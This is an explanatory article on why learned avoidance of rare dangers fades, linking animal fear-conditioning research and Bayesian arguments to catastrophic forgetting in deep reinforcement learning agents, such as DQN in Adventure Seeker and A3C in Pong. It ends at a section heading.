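# Why learned avoidance of rare dangers fades, and what animal fear research explains about it

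## Why avoidance should last, and why it often does not

Avoidance learning is how an animal, a person or an artificial agent learns to prevent a harm. Psychologists have studied it since the early twentieth century, mainly with animals and electric shock, and it matters to clinicians because excessive avoidance is common in anxiety disorders. It also occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards and penalties that follow its actions, and in language models, which developers train to decline harmful requests and may later train further on data without such requests. In all these settings, a learner that successfully avoids a danger also stops collecting evidence about it. The avoidance may then last long after the danger has gone, or fade while the danger is still there.

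### The rat, the tone and the barrier

A typical experiment puts a rat in a box with a low barrier across the middle. A tone sounds, and some seconds later a shock comes through the floor on the rat's side. The tone is the warning signal, a cue that has come to predict harm, and the shock is the aversive event. At first the rat jumps the barrier only after the shock begins. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) classes this as escape, because it ends an event already under way. After some trials the rat jumps when the tone sounds, and no shock comes. This earlier jump is an avoidance response.

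*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of this experiment in terms of reinforcement learning, with a light in place of the tone. Each trial is a path through a set of states. The light puts the animal in State 1. If the animal does nothing, it moves through States 2 to 5 as time passes and is shocked in State 6. Jumping takes a little effort and moves it to a safe state on the other side.

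A policy is a rule that assigns an action, here "stay" or "jump", to each state. A value estimate is how much reward or harm the learner currently expects from a state, or from an action in that state. If a shock counts as −10 and the effort of a jump as −1, a rat with accurate estimates of both will jump.

### What the absence of a shock proves

Now suppose the rat gives a probability of 0.5 to the experimenter having switched the shock generator off. The tone sounds, the rat jumps, and no shock comes. This outcome was certain either way, because the jump prevents the shock even if the generator is on. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so the rat's belief should stay at 0.5, even after a thousand successful jumps.

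A single trial without the jump is much more informative. Say that a working generator delivers a shock on 80% of the trials in which the rat stays put. The rat stays, and nothing happens. This had a probability of 1 with the generator off and 0.2 with it on, so the probability that the generator is on becomes

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17.

Moutoussis and colleagues give the general formula. If p is the prior probability that the situation is benign, and q is the chance of being unharmed when it is not, then an unharmed trial without avoidance changes p to p / (p + q(1 − p)). The new value is always higher than p if q is below 1 and the learner was not already certain either way.

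The size of the increase depends heavily on q. If a shock occurs on 80% of trials, two harmless trials bring the probability of danger below 0.1. If harm occurs only once in a hundred exposures, the first harmless trial lowers that probability only from 0.5 to 0.4975, and it takes 219 harmless trials to bring it below 0.1. A rare danger is therefore hard to disprove, even for a learner that keeps exposing itself to it.

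The ratio of exactly 1 also depends on the jump always working. If it fails 5% of the time, each successful jump is weak evidence that the generator is off, and 43 of them would bring the probability of danger below 0.1.

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion without doing the arithmetic. In Seligman and Johnston's theory, which Krypotos and colleagues review, the animal expects a shock if it stays and no shock if it jumps. Each jump confirms the second expectation but doesn't test the first, which would explain why some dogs kept jumping after the experimenters had permanently turned off the shock.

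### A table that never changes

The simplest reinforcement learning agents store their value estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each action in each state. After every step, the agent moves one entry part of the way toward the outcome it has just observed:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Each update changes only the entry for the action taken. An agent with −10 for staying and −1 for jumping will jump, observe −1, and leave the entry for staying unchanged, however many times it does this. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) describes the tabular agent as one that never forgets what it has learned about its environment, even as its policy changes.

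Many agents also take a random action now and then to explore. The more often they try staying, the more accurate its entry in the table becomes. If the generator is still on, an occasional random stay brings a shock and keeps the entry near −10. If the generator is off, the entry rises with each harmless stay. At α = 0.5 it goes to −5, −2.5, −1.25 and −0.63, so after the fourth trial staying has a higher estimated value than jumping.

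A better learner would not necessarily go back and check the option it avoids. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, studied a choice between one option with a known chance of success and another whose chance of success is fixed but unknown. They proved that, under a broad class of rules for weighting future payoffs, once an optimal learner chooses the known option, it should keep choosing it forever. Choosing that option gives the learner no new information, and so no reason to switch. If jumping is the known option and staying the unknown one, permanent avoidance is compatible with ideal learning.

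### The hot stove effect

Avoidance that was a mistake from the start lasts for the same reason. Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named the "hot stove effect" after this kind of case. They showed that learners who repeat what has succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and against risky and novel options in particular. Learners keep trying an option that looks too good, which corrects the error, but they stop trying one that looks too bad, so that error goes uncorrected.

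Learners can become too pessimistic about an option even if they only sample it less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the first average was positive but only once more if it was negative. After the extra samples, a first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3. The learners' final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% are below zero. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, have no such bias on average, but with normally distributed payoffs most of them still end up too pessimistic.

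The effect also appears in current AI engineering. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) models a system that repeatedly revises its own video-understanding software and rarely retries a change after a bad first trial. One change had an estimated true benefit of 0.65 percentage points, but first trials were noisy and underestimated it by about one point. With those figures, the paper's formula gives about a 54% chance that the system permanently discards the change. Six of 12 runs never adopted it, which is consistent with the model, but 12 runs are too few to establish that first trials underestimate the benefit at all.

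### Four causes of decay

None of this is a reason for avoidance to fade while the danger remains. When it does fade, the cause must be something other than the evidence from successful avoidance. The main candidates are interference through shared parameters, extinction of the warning signal, the passage of time, and a reward that draws the learner toward the danger.

**Interference.** Tables become impractical when there are too many states, so most modern agents use function approximation, which computes value estimates from shared parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Updating the estimate for one state therefore changes the estimates for others, which can erode avoidance. Suppose the estimate for staying put during the tone is the sum of two weights, one for staying and one for the tone, both starting at zero. Shocks drive the sum to −10, with −5 on each weight. If the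 agent then spends long periods staying put safely in silence, where only the weight for staying applies, that weight returns to zero. The estimate for staying during the tone is now −5, so half of the learned danger has disappeared even though the agent has not stayed through another tone.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the effect in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, using a world of two unconnected rooms whose best routes run in opposite directions. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates action values with a neural network, in the first room and moved it to the second a third of the way through training. Its performance in the first room collapsed, even though it always received the room number and so had enough information to tell the rooms apart. A linear learner with separate features for each room kept its performance.

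The problem is worse for avoidance, because an agent that avoids a danger collects little data about it. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one that is only a few steps from a catastrophe and that a good policy rarely or never visits. As the policy improves, these states become a negligible share of the training data. The network is then prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when new training data no longer include the relevant examples, and the agent may periodically return to the catastrophe. Methods designed for safety do not automatically solve this. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that standard safe-learning methods incurred lower safety costs than methods designed to retain old skills, but forgot more.

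Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the warning signal comes repeatedly without the aversive event, and also the procedure that produces this decline. Successful avoidance closely resembles that procedure, since the tone sounds and no shock follows. A learner that credits its own jump for the absence of shock has no reason to revise what it learned about the tone, but one that only records what tends to follow the tone will come to treat it as harmless.

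Moutoussis and colleagues describe how this can happen one state at a time. In the rodent data they discuss, the shock was already off by the time the animals could jump, but they still jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials. They later slowed down, and after 270 trials they stayed on the formerly shocked side for longer than the shock had once taken to arrive. In the model, an animal sometimes jumps a little late and so passes through State 3 without harm. State 3 becomes less aversive, the animal lingers there more often, and the process repeats with later states. The estimates change even though a late jump still prevents the shock and so, by the likelihood argument, is no evidence that the generator is off. If the generator were on, the same drift would presumably continue until the animal waited too long and had to learn again.

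**The passage of time.** The earlier calculation assumed that the generator stays on or stays off. If it can switch, belief should change even when the rat observes nothing. Liu and Zhao (2008), in *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, give the rule for an unobserved process with two states. Applied to the generator, it reads:

chance on tomorrow = (chance on today × chance of staying on) + (chance off today × chance of switching on)

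Suppose that a shock generator that is on stays on the next day with probability 0.95, and one that is off switches on with probability 0.01. A rat that has just had a shock should be certain that the generator is on. With no further information, its estimate of the probability that the generator is still on should fall to 0.62 after ten days, 0.30 after thirty, and eventually 0.17. This forgetting is correct reasoning, because the generator may have switched off since the shock.

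*A Normative Theory of Forgetting* (Brea, Urbanczik and Senn, 2014) uses this idea to explain why fruit flies forget odours paired with shock about twice as fast as odours paired with sugar. In the model, a fly can find out whether an odour is now good or bad only by approaching it. An agent that plans ahead will sometimes approach even when punishment is still slightly more likely than reward, because what it learns may be useful later. The argument requires that the fly survive the punishment and be able to use the information, so it does not extend to catastrophes that leave the learner no chance to act again.

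Human choices also show decay. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, models fitted people's choices better when the value of an unchosen option shrank toward zero by a constant factor on each trial. With a factor of 0.9, an estimate of −10 for staying would rise above −1 in 22 trials, whatever the state of the generator. Researchers often attribute such decay to limited memory.

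A competing reward can also stop avoidance while the memory of the danger is intact. If food worth 12 lies on the shocked side and the shock counts as a loss of 10, staying is worth 12 − 10 = 2, so a rat will stay even if it is certain of the shock. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024) studied this kind of conflict in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*. Hungry rats could avoid a shock by standing on a platform during a tone, but they had to stop pressing a lever for food to do so. Once the experimenters stopped the shocks, avoidance fell significantly after one session, even though the platform was still available.

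By contrast, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, found that people kept up an avoidance response that required them to give up little. This suggests that how much must be given up affects whether avoidance lasts, although the rat study cannot isolate that effect because it had no group that could use the platform without giving anything up. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli*, people avoided less as competing rewards gained influence over their decisions, but they still avoided considerably toward the end of 324 trials, even though none included a shock.

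### Danger gone and danger unseen

In the rat and human experiments on competing rewards, as in the rodent data on late jumping, the shock was no longer a threat when avoidance declined. Giving up avoidance was therefore correct, and the animals or people who persisted wasted effort or missed rewards. For an agent near a danger state, the catastrophe is still just as close, so the same decline is a failure. A learner that avoids perfectly gets identical data in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own record which one it is in.

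This also means that a remedy for one case can do harm in the other. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or less reliably recalled learning weakens the hot stove effect, because the learner returns to options it had rejected. They add that such learning has a drawback, because the learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. A cat that forgets its burn can use a cold stove again, but it may also go back to a hot one.

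The direct way to distinguish the cases is to prevent the avoidance response. When Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this with the shock off, the agent's aversive estimates had to fall only far enough for it to begin staying of its own accord. Ordinary experience of staying without being shocked then lowered them further. With the generator on, the same test would restore the avoidance by delivering shocks, which a rat can tolerate.

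The result is very different for a rare catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe has a payoff of −10,000 and strikes once in a hundred exposures when the danger is real, while avoidance still has a payoff of −1. A learner that considers only the current trial should stop avoiding when the probability that the danger is real falls below 0.01. If that probability starts at 0.5, it takes 458 harmless exposures to fall that far. If the danger is real, the learner has about a 1% chance of getting through all of them without a catastrophe.

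## How a reinforcement learning agent forgets a catastrophe

A deep reinforcement learning agent, which estimates values or chooses actions with a neural network, can return to a catastrophe without any evidence that the danger has passed. The cause is a loop between what the agent does and what it trains on:

1. The agent crashes several times, and training on those crashes gives it a policy that avoids them.
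2. The safe policy produces data with few crashes, and eventually none.
3. Training on these data changes the network's shared weights, and so changes the value estimates for dangerous states that the agent no longer visits.
4. If the estimates there rise far enough, the agent enters those states and crashes again.

The new crashes restore the avoidance, and the cycle repeats. In work first released in 2016, Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to occasionally hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

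### What one update changes

Q-learning, the method that DQN agents use, estimates Q(s, a). This is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the agent computes a target from the reward r and the next state s′:

y = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the step ends in a crash, there is no next state and the target is just r. Even without a penalty, then, a crash deprives the agent of all later rewards. With γ = 0.99, receiving 0.9 per step indefinitely is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90, while collecting a last reward of 1 and falling off a cliff is worth 1.

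The agent then moves its weights θ so that the estimate gets closer to the target:

θ ← θ + α × (y − Q(s, a)) × ∇Q(s, a)

As before, α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) measures how strongly each weight affects this estimate, and in a network most weights affect other estimates too.

Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, work out how much an update at one input changes the output at another. For small updates, the change is proportional to the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the weights, which measures how much the outputs depend on the same weights. Learning without forgetting would require this overlap to be zero for every other input. A table can achieve that, but it can't generalise from one state to similar ones.

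### A line fitted with and without the crash

Suppose an agent moves along a hill that runs from position 0 to a cliff at position 1. For simplicity, each position has a single value, and the agent estimates these values by fitting a straight line to its data. It has recorded values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at positions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and one crash worth −10 at position 1.

The least-squares line through these four points has a slope of about −10.2 and predicts about −6.0 at the edge, so an agent that moves toward higher predicted values will walk away from the cliff. If the crash drops out of the data, the least-squares line through the remaining points has a slope of +1 and predicts +1.0 at the edge, so the place where the agent crashed has the highest predicted value on the hill.

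All three remaining data points are correct, and the new line fits them perfectly. The training error is therefore zero, so an engineer who checks it will see no sign that anything has gone wrong.

Ordinary experience in the middle of the hill changes the agent's prediction at the cliff edge more than its prediction for the middle. An update at one position changes the prediction at another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients. For a line, the overlap between positions p and q is p × q + 1. An update at position 0.5 has an overlap of 1.25 with itself and 1.5 with the edge, at position 1, so it moves the prediction at the edge 1.2 times as much as the prediction at 0.5.

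A neural network is more flexible than a line and could fit all four points. But once the crash is missing from the data, the prediction at the edge depends only on how training at other positions changes the shared weights. The prediction won't necessarily rise, but it is most likely to when rewards increase toward the danger, as they do here.

### How crashes leave the training data

A DQN agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches drawn from it. This slows forgetting, because old crashes stay available for a while. Suppose the buffer holds a million steps, 100 of which are crashes, and each batch contains 32 steps. The expected number of crashes per batch is 32 × 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.0032, so a crash appears about once in 313 batches. Most buffers, once full, discard the oldest step whenever a new one arrives. After a million steps without a crash,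 the buffer no longer holds any crashes to train on.

Even if the replay buffer never discards anything, crashes make up a smaller share of it as it grows. If the agent collects ten million steps and only 100 of them are crashes, a crash appears about once in every 3,125 batches of 32 steps.

An experiment with current algorithms shows that an agent's performance follows the contents of its replay buffer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. One agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a replay buffer that held up to a million steps in this experiment. The agent kept its skill at the first task throughout training on the second and began to lose it only around step 1.25 million. By then the buffer had discarded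 half of the first task's data, and the remaining half made up a quarter of its contents.

Two other agents forgot the first task soon after the switch. One used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discards each round of data after training on it. The other, Drama, trains a PPO agent inside a learned model of the environment, so having such a model did not by itself prevent forgetting. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks together, all three agents did about as well on each task as agents trained on that task alone. The networks were therefore large enough to hold all four skills, and the order of the data caused the forgetting. This experiment differs from the catastrophe loop in that the researchers removed the old data by changing the task, whereas an agent in the loop removes examples of the danger from its own data by avoiding it.

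### Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole

Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the whole loop in its simplest form. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, and each episode starts with s between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward for the turn is s, so it increases as the player climbs to the right. A player who goes past either end of the hill falls off, and the episode ends.

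The solution is to go right while below some threshold and left while above it. The threshold doesn't have to be precise. A player who turns back at 0.95 falls on that turn only if the noise exceeds six standard deviations.

A DQN with a single hidden layer of 128 units quickly learned a good policy and avoided the edge. With further training, its policy collapsed to moving right in every position, which takes the agent from the middle of the hill to the edge in about 50 turns. The agent kept dying periodically for as long as it kept learning. The network was large enough for the task, since it had represented a good policy earlier.

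The DQN also kept failing in Cart-Pole, where the reward does not draw the agent toward danger as Adventure Seeker's reward draws it toward the cliff. In this standard test, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It gets a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen, and it fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either end. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled at a constant rate of catastrophes per turn.

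These results fit the forgetting loop but don't establish it. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often during training, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. It should have helped if missing crash data were the whole problem. One possible reason it didn't is that an agent learns little from the crash itself, because by then it is too late to act. In Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues found that an agent five moves from a fall can no longer prevent it, so it needs to learn about earlier states. Their solution was a separate model that predicts danger several steps ahead.

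An agent can also collapse repeatedly because its replay buffer holds too many failures rather than too few. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a DQN trained on a sparse version of the game's rewards peaked and collapsed repeatedly, and its win rate was 10.6% after 10,000 episodes. The paper attributes this to too many deaths in the 50,000-step buffer, each with a penalty of 50, and too few positive experiences. When the researchers added small rewards for hitting question blocks, the win rate rose to 93.4%. A graph that shows an agent improving and then failing again is therefore not enough to diagnose forgetting.

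### Turning learning off in Pong

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran a more direct test in *Trial without Error*, which studied how a human could prevent an agent from causing catastrophes while it trained on Atari games. In Pong, they defined the catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The normal game gives no reason to avoid this, so the agent had to learn to avoid it from penalties.

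The agent used A3C, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. It updated its network every 20 steps and had no replay buffer. A human blocked every catastrophic action and penalized the agent for trying it, and an automatic blocker trained on the human's decisions later took over. Counting the attempts therefore showed how often the agent would have caused a catastrophe without protection.

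After the agent had mastered Pong, it still attempted a catastrophe about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that A3C normally picks actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so an unlikely action occasionally comes up. The second was that continued training was eroding what the agent had learned. To test these explanations, they ran the agent with its most probable action always chosen, with the learning rate set to zero, and with both changes. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

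| Choice of action | Learning on | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random, by probability | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

When the randomness was removed but learning continued, the measured rate of attempts was more than six times as high. Turning off learning cut the rate to a quarter in the agent with randomness and to zero in the one without. Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the ordinary agent's network assigned to a catastrophic action after the agent had mastered the game. It varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3, or from about one attempt in a billion opportunities to about one in three.

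The comparison keeps the game and the penalty the same but varies whether the network's weights keep updating. It shows that continued learning caused most of the attempts, and that the network already had weights that would have kept it safe. It also explains how an agent can look safe in one evaluation and fail a later one if it keeps training in between.

The test doesn't show which part of learning causes the damage, because a learning rate of zero stops every kind of weight change, and some of those changes may be unrelated to missing crash data. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's preferred action changes during training. In a version of DQN playing Atari games, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median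 answer was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

This churn persisted when Schaul and colleagues fixed the distribution of the training data, so it can occur even when old experience remains in that data. It fell sharply only when they replaced deep learning with a linear method. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) adds that unintended changes in values and in policies amplify each other.

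Churn could therefore account for some of the attempts in Pong. Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn mostly switches between actions with nearly equal values, and they found less of it when the gaps between values were larger. An action with a huge penalty should be valued far below the alternatives, so a random switch would be likely to pick it only after the estimated penalty had already shrunk. If the same pattern holds for A3C, churn is less likely to account for all of the attempts. A cleaner test would leave learning on and compare agents that keep training on past catastrophes with agents that don't. The failed attempt by Lipton and colleagues to oversample catastrophic states comes close to this, but it doesn't settle the question.

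### Why a larger penalty does not cure it

Increasing the penalty for a catastrophe may not stop an agent from returning to it. Saunders and colleagues used a large penalty in the baseline they compared with human intervention. After an initial period in which humans blocked catastrophes, the agent was free to cause them but received a penalty for each one. The penalty exceeded the best total reward an agent had achieved in an episode by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no later gain could have made a catastrophe worthwhile. The catastrophe rate still did not appear to converge to zero in either game.

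The agent forgets because of how Q-learning computes its targets. The penalty enters the target only on a step that ends in a catastrophe. On every other step, the target is the ordinary reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, which is not the one with the penalty. Once the agent's data contain no catastrophes, the targets are the same whether the penalty was 10 or 10,000.

The same thing happens in the hill example. If the crash is worth −1,000 instead of −10, the line fitted to all four points has a slope of about −1,020. Without the crash, the slope is still +1.

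A larger penalty makes the avoidance last longer, but not in proportion to its size. Suppose each round of training on crash-free data closes 1% of the gap between the current slope and +1. After a crash worth −10, the slope takes 241 rounds to become positive, at which point the agent turns toward the cliff. After a crash worth −1,000, it takes 690 rounds. A penalty a hundred times larger therefore makes the avoidance last less than three times as long.

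Very large penalties also cause practical problems. Some agents, including the Space Invaders agent in the study by Saunders and colleagues, clip all rewards to between −1 and +1 to keep training stable, so a catastrophe can't be given a penalty larger than the reward for a whole game.

Directly limiting the expected cost of unsafe behaviour does not prevent forgetting either. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found the same pattern in constrained policy optimization, which works this way. Some related methods use a penalty that rises when costs exceed a limit and falls when they stay below it. With these methods, a long safe period can reduce the penalty, in addition to any forgetting in the network.

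### The loop in newer agents

The experiments with Adventure Seeker, Cart-Pole and Pong used small networks and algorithms that are now old. Recent studies confirm parts of the loop in newer agents, but none repeats the Pong test.

Sandhu and Parr observed forgetting in a task that never changed in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026). They trained a PPO agent to cross a grid of four rooms, from the top left to the bottom right. By about the 50th round of training, its value network had begun to overestimate the value of positions along the left wall. By the 60th, the agent had learned to avoid the bottom-left room, so it collected little data there. Performance collapsed between rounds 80 and 90 because the agent's policy inside that room had become much worse. The agent recovered by avoiding the room altogether, although the best policy sometimes goes through it.

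Here the agent's own behaviour removed the data, as in the catastrophe loop. But the agent lost its skill in a harmless room and came to avoid the room too much, which resembles the hot stove effect more than a return to danger. Sandhu and Parr prevented the collapse by letting a separate policy keep exploring before committing to each change. This is reasonable in a grid of rooms, but near a cliff the exploring policy would have to risk falling off.

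Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, propose a way to measure forgetting without waiting for an agent to fail. They update a learner on data drawn from its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so a learner that retains everything should, on average, make the same predictions afterwards. They prove that exact Bayesian learners pass this test, which agrees with the earlier calculation that the rat's belief should not change after a successful jump. A DQN on Cart-Pole failed the test, and its forgetting rose and fell with the size of its learning errors. Some forgetting may be useful, since networks in their other experiments learned fastest with a moderate amount of it. The measure covers any change in prediction, so a high score does not mean that an agent is about to cause a catastrophe.

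A safe policy can also prevent an agent from learning about a danger in the first place. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes this problem in safety filters, which check a robot's intended actions and correct the dangerous ones. The usual training method fills the replay buffer with the choices of a cautious policy, such as never grasping a bag. The network that estimates safety then gets few examples of what happens when the robot drags the bag along a table, the kind of action it will have to evaluate in use.

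In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot together with a network that predicts whether it will fall. They reasoned that falls become rare as the robot improves, so a predictor trained on recent data would forget how falls happen. To prevent this, they stored unsafe experience in a separate buffer and drew a fixed share of every batch from it. Their robot fell less often than the alternatives they tested, but it differed from them in several ways besides the buffer, so the result doesn't show how much the buffer contributed.

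## How animals keep avoiding a shock they no longer receive

Two-factor theory in psychology implies a loop much like the one that returns a learning agent to a catastrophe. Orval Mowrer proposed the theory in 1947 to explain why animals learn to avoid a shock. This was a puzzle because a rat that jumps when the tone sounds gains only the absence of a shock, and the behaviourists who then dominated psychology would not accept an event that had not happened as a cause of behaviour.

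Mowrer's solution was that jumping brings an immediate reward, a drop in fear. The rat fears the tone because shocks have followed it, which is the theory's Pavlovian factor. Jumping takes the rat away from the tone or turns it off, and the relief makes the rat more likely to jump again, which is the instrumental factor. Krypotos and colleagues explain that Mowrer saw the missing shock as only a by-product of the rat's escape from the tone.

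### Why the theory predicts a relapse

If an animal fears the tone because shocks follow it, that fear should fall each time the tone sounds without a shock. This happens every time the animal avoids the shock by jumping.

Suppose fear starts at 1, each trial without a shock removes a tenth of what remains, and the rat jumps only while its fear is at least 0.2. After 16 jumps, its fear is 0.185, so on the next trial it stays where it is. If the generator is still on, the rat gets a shock, its fear returns and it starts jumping again.

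How often the rat is shocked depends on how much fear each shock restores. If a single shock brings fear back to 1, the rat is shocked once every 17 trials. If a shock closes only a tenth of the gap between current fear and 1, fear rises to 0.27 and the rat makes three or four jumps before the next shock. Here, its average fear over a long period equals the share of trials that end in a shock. So a rat that needs a fear of 0.2 to jump avoids shocks very poorly, because it must be shocked on at least a fifth of its trials.

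The agent in Adventure Seeker died periodically in the same pattern as the rat's shocks, but for a different reason. The rat hears the tone on every trial and learns that it is harmless, which is called extinction. The agent stays away from the cliff edge and forgets it through interference. Storing values in a table would protect the agent but not Mowrer's rat, because each jump would update the entry for the tone.

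### Dogs that kept jumping

The best-known evidence against this prediction comes from Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953), who worked with dogs that had learned to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that came before a shock. The experimenters then turned the shock off for good and kept sounding the buzzer. The dogs went on jumping for a long time, although according to two-factor theory their fear should have faded and the jumping should have stopped.

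Krypotos and colleagues take this as evidence that avoidance can continue without fear. That conclusion holds only if the dogs were no longer afraid, which they infer from the usual effect of extinction. If relief from fear strengthens escape, patients who leave a feared situation while still very afraid should learn to escape from it. But Krypotos and colleagues cite clinical evidence from exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Patients who stopped while their fear was high improved about as much as those who waited for it to fall.

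Solomon and Wynne (1954) thought that the dogs' fear had survived. In their account, called anxiety conservation, a practised dog jumps so soon after the signal that its fear has no time to develop and therefore cannot extinguish. If the dog is slow on some trial, fear builds up, the jump brings strong relief, and the dog is quick again for many trials. They also proposed a principle of partial irreversibility, which holds that fear learned from very intense shock never extinguishes completely. Some dogs' hearts still reacted to the warning signal months or even years after the last shock.

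Anxiety conservation predicts that a dog's fear should return if something stops it from jumping, while the idea of avoidance without fear does not. When Solomon and colleagues blocked the dogs' way with a glass barrier, their fear returned. But anxiety conservation does not explain the quick jumps, because if a dog jumps before it is afraid, fear cannot be causing the jump on that trial.

### Rodents that stopped in the end

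Other animals do eventually give up avoiding the shock. In the rodent data described earlier, jumps became faster over the first 20 trials without shock but had slowed greatly by trial 270. This analysis first appeared in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning* (Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues, 2008). Before those trials, the animals received a shock about ten seconds after a light and could not avoid it, so they learned to avoid it only after it had stopped.

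Two-factor theory explains the early part of this result well. The light was frightening and jumping took the animal away from it, so relief would strengthen the jump even when no shock was coming. The theory also correctly predicts that avoidance will eventually fade. But it predicts that this will happen sooner than it does, because the same jumps that strengthen the response should also remove the fear that drives it.

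How long avoidance lasts also depends on the animal. Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, compared two strains of laboratory rat: the Sprague-Dawley and the Wistar-Kyoto, an inbred strain that is unusually withdrawn and sensitive to stress. In the standard task, a tone sounds for a minute, and then brief shocks come every three seconds. Pressing a lever during that minute cancels the shocks. Wistar-Kyoto rats learn this faster and keep pressing for longer once the shocks stop. Raising the shock current from 1 to 2 milliamps did not make either strain learn faster, but it made the Wistar-Kyoto rats take even longer to stop pressing.

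Sprague-Dawley rats show what looks like the predicted relapse. Even while the shocks are still on, they avoid less at the start of a session than at the end of the previous one, then recover within a few trials. Psychologists call this warm-up. Extinction of fear is an unlikely cause, because the lapse follows the break between sessions rather than a run of successful jumps. The recovery doesn't depend on new shocks, since warm-up also occurs in sessions without any. Ordinary forgetting also seems unlikely, because a break of half an hour is enough to produce the lapse.

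### A habit that outlives the fear

The actor-critic model, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps Mowrer's two factors but does not require fear at the moment of the jump. The critic learns the value of each state, and the actor learns how strongly to favour each action in that state. Both learn from the same prediction error, the difference between the outcome and the critic's prediction. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, match the critic to Mowrer's Pavlovian factor and the actor to his instrumental one.

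Suppose past shocks have given the warning signal a value of −1 in the critic. The rat jumps to safety, which is worth 0. The prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1, meaning the outcome was better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both parts, the tendency to jump rises by 0.1 and the signal's value rises to −0.9. The next jump produces an error of 0.9, the one after that 0.81, and so on.

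| Jump number | Signal's value before the jump | Prediction error | Total rise in tendency to jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 10 | −0.387 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 50 | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

The errors form the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which sums to 10, so the tendency to jump rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and then stays there. By that point the signal has lost all its negative value. The animal is no longer afraid, but it keeps jumping because the actor changes only when an outcome differs from what the critic predicted.

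More generally, the total rise equals the initial fear multiplied by the actor's learning rate and divided by the critic's. A critic that learns ten times more slowly would leave a habit ten times as strong, because the jump brings relief for longer. When Myers and colleagues simulated the two strains, they also used a slower critic for Wistar-Kyoto rats, with a learning rate of 0.005 compared with 0.05 for Sprague-Dawley rats. They found that this rate mainly affected how fast avoidance extinguished.

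### How a small cost undoes the habit

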